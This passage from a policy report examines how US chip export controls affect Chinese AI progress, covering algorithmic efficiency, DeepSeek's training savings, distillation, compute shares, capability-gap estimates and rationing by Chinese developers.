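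If the gains from better algorithms depend strongly enough on scale, limited compute could cap a rival's progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the usual model of capability, A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, with the extreme case min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only while a developer has enough compute to use them. If a rival's compute is 2, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves its capability at 4, and it can improve further only by getting more chips. A leader with compute of 10 already has a capability of 100 when A is 10.

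Nobody has shown that AI works like this extreme case. The paper also suggests that recent algorithms may favour large training runs because developers have been planning for them. Developers who expected a lasting chip shortage would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a smaller scale.

### How much compute it takes to find new methods

A chip shortage could also slow the discovery of new algorithms. To estimate how much compute such discoveries require, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, the paper estimates the number of operations in the published experiments and the speed of the hardware.

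Many of the 36 algorithmic innovations needed little compute. The inventors of the transformer ran their 2017 experiments on one machine with eight chips, each far slower than an H100. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them took many chips. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if a regulator had limited every researcher to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

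Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. By 2028, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ operations, which about a thousand H100s could perform in about a month. A leading Chinese company could easily supply that much computing power.

But Barnett's study counts only successful experiments that researchers published. If a laboratory tried a hundred ideas for each one that worked, using that much compute on each, it would use 10²⁶ operations, as many as a very large training run. The study also leaves out later tests at larger scale and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These omissions probably matter a great deal, because OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research.

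Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress either. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. The transformer took little compute to invent, but its full value appeared only in large training runs. A laboratory limited to eight H100s might have invented it without realising how good it was.

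### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek's V3 model is a good example of what efficiency can do. Its technical report describes three large savings.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took

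6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation. But the resulting model would also have been better, so the real saving is much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that using only some of the parameters for each token typically gives about a twofold saving.

The second saving was in memory. To write the next word, a language model uses stored data about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this data can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek introduced a way to compress the data in an earlier model, V2, reducing its size by 93 per cent compared with DeepSeek's previous large model. The same memory could then hold the data for about 15 times as much text, which is especially useful to a company short of high-bandwidth memory.

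DeepSeek also did most of V3's large multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An Nvidia H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Errors from the shorter numbers can build up over billions of additions, so DeepSeek used higher precision for adding up partial results and for the most sensitive parts of the model.

V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It said in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes staff and the cost of buying the chips. If DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, as Amodei believed, the run used less than 1 per cent of the chip-hours available to it in a year. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor measure of what DeepSeek spent to become capable of training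 V3.

V3 still took little compute to train for what it could do. Meta had used about 30.8 million H100-hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier and was no better on most tests. But Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token, so the comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's lead over the best American methods, which companies such as OpenAI did not publish.

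Later Chinese models added more savings. In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, in which a small component scores all the earlier tokens and the main model then uses only 2,048 of them, less than 2 per cent of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek cut the price of its service by more than half at the same time. Kimi K2, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, an even smaller share than V3. Moonshot trained it with a version of Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that, in the company's earlier experiments, needed about half as much compute as the standard method. For a later version, K2 Thinking, Moonshot stored the experts as 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubled the speed of generating text.

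Several of these savings apply mainly to running models, where China's shortage is likely to hurt most. They help less with training better models.

### Did scarcity produce these methods?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money. Some of DeepSeek's engineering was a direct response to the controls. Because the H800's links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, DeepSeek avoided a common way of splitting each layer of a model between chips, which needs fast links. It also wrote its own code to send data while the chips were calculating.

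The larger ideas mostly came from places with plenty of chips. Google researchers developed sparse experts for language models years before the controls, and an American researcher created Muon. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for V3, and thinks even this may overstate its share, because developers tend to cite their own work. American companies also want to save compute, since they can use what they save to build a better model or serve more customers.

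Chip scarcity probably affected which methods DeepSeek chose and how hard it worked on them more than which methods existed. That would fit the growth in Chinese research on compressing models after 2022, although the evidence for a causal link there is also weak. With unlimited chips, DeepSeek might have published fewer ways to save compute and trained a better model, but nobody can observe that case.

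Barnett's catalogue can't settle this, because it covers years when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Researchers short of compute might run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas. Barnett thinks strict limits could push research towards methods that suit small systems. If so, the controls would raise *a* in the formula for the developers they were meant to hold back.

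### Distillation as borrowed compute

A developer can also save compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model, so it does not need to repeat all the trial and error behind those outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because these models look more efficient than their methods are.

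DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Researchers trained one copy at length by trial and error on problems, and it then solved 47 per cent of the questions in a hard mathematics competition. They trained another copy on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and it solved 72.6 per cent. The second method also took much less compute, not counting what DeepSeek had already used for R1.

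There is less public evidence about how far Chinese developers have distilled American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing and developers can include it in training data by accident.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company linked the accounts to its three rivals through internet addresses and other technical records, which outsiders cannot check. It also campaigns for tighter controls. Still, the accusation is specific, and the Chinese companies had an obvious motive.

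Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which suggests that the three relied on Claude to very different degrees. DeepSeek used several times as many examples just to distil R1 into small models. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude, if well chosen, could improve a model's reasoning or coding, but they can't account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

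Distillation has other limits. The student needs a good model to start from, and training can't begin until the teacher is available to query, so the student always starts behind. Distillation also copies some skills better than others. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond existing models might still require stronger base models and more large-scale practice, both of which take a lot of compute. Distillation can shorten a follower's delay considerably, but a country that depended on it could not expect to take the lead.

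American laboratories have tried to make copying harder. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since 2024, showing users a summary instead, because step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training a student model. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services, checks some customers' identities more strictly and looks for query patterns typical of distillation. It also shares signs of distillation campaigns with other developers.

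None of this can stop distillation completely while a laboratory sells its model to the public, since every useful answer is also a possible training example. Someone who wants a million answers can spread the queries over thousands of accounts, and Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 at once. A laboratory that kept its best model private would be much better protected and could still use the model for its own research, but it would lose customers.

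### Efficiency helps the leader too

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better algorithms let more developers reach any given level of ability, but that the developer with the most compute still gets the best model and usually discovers new abilities first. Amodei's point that American companies would apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to many more chips is an example of this argument.

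Suppose the leader has 700 units of effective compute, the rival has 100, and some ability requires 500. If efficiency improves sixfold for both, the rival has 600 units and gains the ability. The leader now has 4,200, still seven times as much as the rival, and may have gained new abilities too. A policy meant to deny the rival that ability has therefore failed, while one meant to preserve the leader's advantage is unaffected.

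This argument is right about the ratio, but the ratio may not matter much. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, seven times as much compute adds about 0.33 points, somewhat more than half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For many jobs the weaker model will be good enough. A company translating documents, for example, gains little from a better model once its existing one rarely makes mistakes.

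Openly published Chinese methods also help the leader, because American companies can copy DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, while DeepSeek can't see OpenAI's or Anthropic's unpublished methods. But distillation helps the rival, which can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models. A leader that sells access to its models therefore gives away some of the results of its methods, even if it keeps the methods secret.

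*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) studies whether cheaply trained models catch up with the most expensive ones. It finds that keeping methods private could slow this substantially, but that cheaper models still catch up in the long run as long as at least some progress reaches everyone.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving algorithms, which could shift the argument in the leader's favour. METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic gave access to internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80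 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

If this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. If the new methods spread quickly, a rival with a seventh of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 0.9 years instead of 1.8. But if the leader kept its methods secret and the rival kept improving threefold a year, the leader's advantage in effective compute would triple every year, rising from 7 to 1 today to 63 to 1 in two years.

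METR's report offers some support for the second possibility. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It would not have done this if its rivals already knew everything important.

Chips may also become more important to research as AI takes over more of it, as Anthropic has argued. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

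(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A rival with equally good researchers and a seventh of the leader's research compute would progress at about 42 per cent of the leader's speed. If AI systems did all the research, the labour would also run on chips, and a rival with a seventh of the chips for both labour and research compute would progress at a seventh of the leader's speed, or about 14 per cent. The exponents behind these estimates are assumptions, but human researchers still matter, so the true figure today is probably much closer to 42 per cent.

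Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that AI itself therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR explains the cause differently, but under either explanation a laboratory with few chips would struggle to achieve the same acceleration.

Using AI systems as researchers weakens Barnett's conclusion that export controls will hardly slow algorithmic progress. The 36 innovations came from years when people had nearly all the ideas, and a group with eight chips could come up with a good one. A laboratory that uses thousands of AI systems as researchers needs chips to run them before it can test any of their ideas.

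The advantage may still be smaller than these calculations suggest. METR's evidence comes from one company, and mostly from tasks with clear answers. Chinese developers can also use their own models for research, which don't have to be the best in the world to write code and run experiments. Those developers can also learn from any released American model, even when the methods behind it stay secret.

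## What has happened to Chinese AI under the restrictions

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American ones. China had about a seventh as much compute as the United States, and its six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese models have kept improving throughout the restrictions, with no sign of a limit so far. It is much harder to say how large these gaps would have been without export controls.

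### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of capability. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap rises and falls as companies release new models. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145, a level that American models had passed roughly four months earlier. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released another leading model between September and early December, and all three also scored about 145. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. At the end of the year, these Chinese developers were still at a level that American ones had passed more than eight months before. (Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the index could miss a small improvement.)

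The delay then shortened again. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. The gap in points was nearly as large as at the end of 2025, and at the frontier's earlier pace of 14 points a year it would have represented about seven months of progress. The delay in months probably fell mainly because American models were improving faster, so a gap of about the same size took less time to cover.

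Several estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models cover the rest of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Chinese models itself. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3 from two indexes, one by Epoch AI and one by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes DeepSeek's own estimate for its V4 model.

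| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's technical paper | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 |

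Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come as close as Kimi K3 did for at least another six months. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

### Why the estimates differ

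On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI added tests with unpublished questions, which developers are much less likely to have trained on. One of these, PortBench, tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same weakness in Zhipu's model. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8.

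CAISI belongs to the government department that writes the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running V4 properly.

To turn the scores into a single number, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

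and picks the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 is 460 points below GPT-5.5, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12 times as good. If V4 had a 10 per cent chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of nearly 60 per cent.

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which is harder to interpret. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford estimate that it fell from more than 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into one trend. Percentages also understate differences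 between high scores. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 scored 90, so V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.

The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes measure different things. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at coding. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A company choosing a coding assistant might care more about the Artificial Analysis index, but Epoch AI's broader index is the better guide to overall ability.

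### Models that outsiders cannot use

These estimates mostly compare released models, which may not include the best American ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then judged the model too dangerous for general release. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3.

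American models were at Kimi K3's level about five months ago, whether or not Mythos Preview is included in the comparison. Including it does change how long China may need to reach the present frontier. From the recent trend, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would make the gap harder to measure.

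In cyber security, part of that gap closed sooner. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 software flaws in July, and the model never gained full control of the target. The most capable American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in this field.

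That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The American developer's comparison implies a gap of five months, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is probably the same model. A British government estimate reported by The Decoder had already put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A gap of about half a year has therefore been normal for some time. The worry is that anyone can now download a model with these abilities and remove its safeguards.

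### China's share of the world's compute

The gap in compute is far larger. Epoch AI used customs records and production figures to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China made itself.

These shares are based on where the chips are, so they exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is right, including it would raise the Chinese share to about 16 per cent, though American companies also use data centres abroad. Chinese figures are also generally less complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, and Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its separate estimates of who owns the world's AI chips.

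Individual data centres differ even more. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site holds only Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and cost $6.4 billion.

Horinger is still large enough to train a very good model. If its chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Colossus 2 could do the same run in three or four days, so its owner could train about 14 such models in the time Huawei needed for one. Huawei would also have to make more than 100,000 Ascend chips work together, and it may prefer to divide the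 site among many customers.

Larger training runs would be a serious problem for Horinger. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take well over a year. Epoch AI expects the site to grow by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028, but the compute used in frontier training has been growing more than fourfold a year.

Until the end of 2025, leading Chinese developers used little compute for training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023 and perhaps a sixteenth of what it used for GPT-5. Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took about 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored lower, though it came out nine months earlier. China had enough chips for much larger training runs than Moonshot's. Developers probably kept their runs small because they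 also needed chips to run experiments and serve customers, and because each company had only a small part of the national total.

### Revenue and rationing

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Zhipu, one of the best known, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although its revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

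But revenue understates how much people use Chinese models. Many Chinese companies offer their services cheaply or free, and Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* partly attributes this to policy and customers' payment habits. A developer also earns nothing when someone downloads its open-weight model and runs it elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that such models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track.

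Rationing is better evidence of a chip shortage. After releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarises a South China Morning Post article. Zhipu had capped sign-ups for its coding product, and Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays that November. Although American companies also sometimes limit use when demand jumps, Moonshot is unlikely to have turned away paying customers just when it had its best product to sell if it could easily have bought or rented more chips. Chinese chips did not solve the problem either. Egypt Independent quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that developers who turn to Chinese chipmakers "can't get the volume".

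### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have described a shortage since at least 2024, when DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called the chip embargo his company's main problem. At the Tsinghua meeting in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap with the United States might be widening. The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* notes that Zhipu had just made its debut on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Tang therefore had good reason to sound confident, which makes his warning more believable. But it was not a very good forecast, since Zhipu released a model five months later that was only about six months behind. In April, DeepSeek had written that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months, a rare admission in a paper introducing a new product.

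DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known case of a delay. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after the success of R1, but that the company could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept the Ascend chips for running the model, and missed its planned release date. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits other evidence, including an Epoch AI study of about 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese developers, which found that the developers still relied on Nvidia and were exploring Chinese alternatives.

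This failure may reflect the state of Huawei's software in 2025 more than a permanent limit. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Even if the claim is true, it would show only that a large training run is possible on Chinese chips, not that it costs as little or works as well as one on Nvidia's.

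### Military use

Public evidence on military AI is thin, but it suggests that some uses need very little compute. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's publicly available Llama models to build a tool for handling intelligence. The model had 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit easily in the memory of a single H20 chip. No plausible limit on China's total supply of chips would prevent a project of that size.

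Recent cyber attacks also suggest that an attacker can do real damage without the best model. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network with no one defending it in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven.

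Other military uses could need far more chips. An intelligence agency that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once to search for software flaws would compete with Moonshot and ByteDance for the same chips. The controls might limit operations on that scale, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check whether they have.

### The missing comparison

To find out what the controls achieved, researchers would need to compare China with a similar country that could buy all the chips it wanted, but no such country exists. The available comparisons are rough, but they show that a developer can fall behind even without export controls.

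AI progress depends heavily on talent, management and choice of methods as well as compute. The French company Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, but in May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142. Google has more compute than almost anyone. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* earlier estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. Yet in July 2026 scaling01 found Google behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index.

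Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even without the restrictions. But the chip shortage is part of the reason they have less money, because a company that turns customers away earns less and is less attractive to investors. Blaming the whole spending gap on money therefore underestimates the effect of the controls.

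The earlier formula for the length of a delay suggests that the controls added roughly three or four months to the gap between the best American and Chinese models. If the American advantage in compute is 7 to 1 and both sides' training runs keep growing at the recent pace, the formula puts China seven to nine months behind. If the advantage had been 3 to 1 without controls, which is within the Institute for Progress' range for unlimited H200 sales, the delay would have been four to five months. On these assumptions, the controls also more than halved China's compute relative to America's. That would affect how many people and companies can use AI much more than it affects the gap between the best models.

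This calculation describes the controls as they were, including their leaks and reversals, and part of the shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice. It also ignores how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If the American part is large, Chinese models will stay a fairly constant distance behind whatever American developers release, so a steady gap would be poor evidence of what China could do alone. American officials have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts see greater efficiency as another explanation.

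### What would tell the positions apart

Chinese models are slightly behind and Chinese compute is far behind, which is consistent with all three positions on export controls. People who expect the controls to limit China's progress can say that distillation is hiding a weakness, which will show once training runs outgrow Chinese data centres. Those who expect the controls to fail can say that China has nearly caught up using a tenth of the world's chips. The argument that the controls delay China is the simplest fit, because the measured gap of four to eight months is close to what the formula gives. But the formula has so many uncertain inputs that it would have fitted a wide range of results.

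Future evidence should separate the positions better:

| Observation | If controls hold China down | If controls fail | If controls only delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on non-public tests once leading models take 10²⁷ operations or more | Grows past a year | Almost disappears | Stays under a year, or grows slowly |
| A Chinese model at Mythos Preview's level | Not before the second half of 2027 | Early 2027 or sooner, followed by Chinese models that take the lead | Around March 2027 |
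| Effect of a successful crackdown on distillation | The gap widens and keeps widening | Little change | The gap widens by a few months and then settles |
| Rationing by Chinese AI companies | Gets worse as demand grows | Ends as Chinese chips become plentiful | Continues, but at higher levels of use |

An observer would still have to check how China reached each result. If a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview with 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips, for example, that would be evidence of weak enforcement, but little evidence of whether China could manage with Huawei's chips.

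The test involving Mythos Preview will come first. From the trend in Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's level between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027, but finds no date at which Chinese models would catch up with the American frontier. The same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index shows Chinese models overtaking the American frontier in late 2027.
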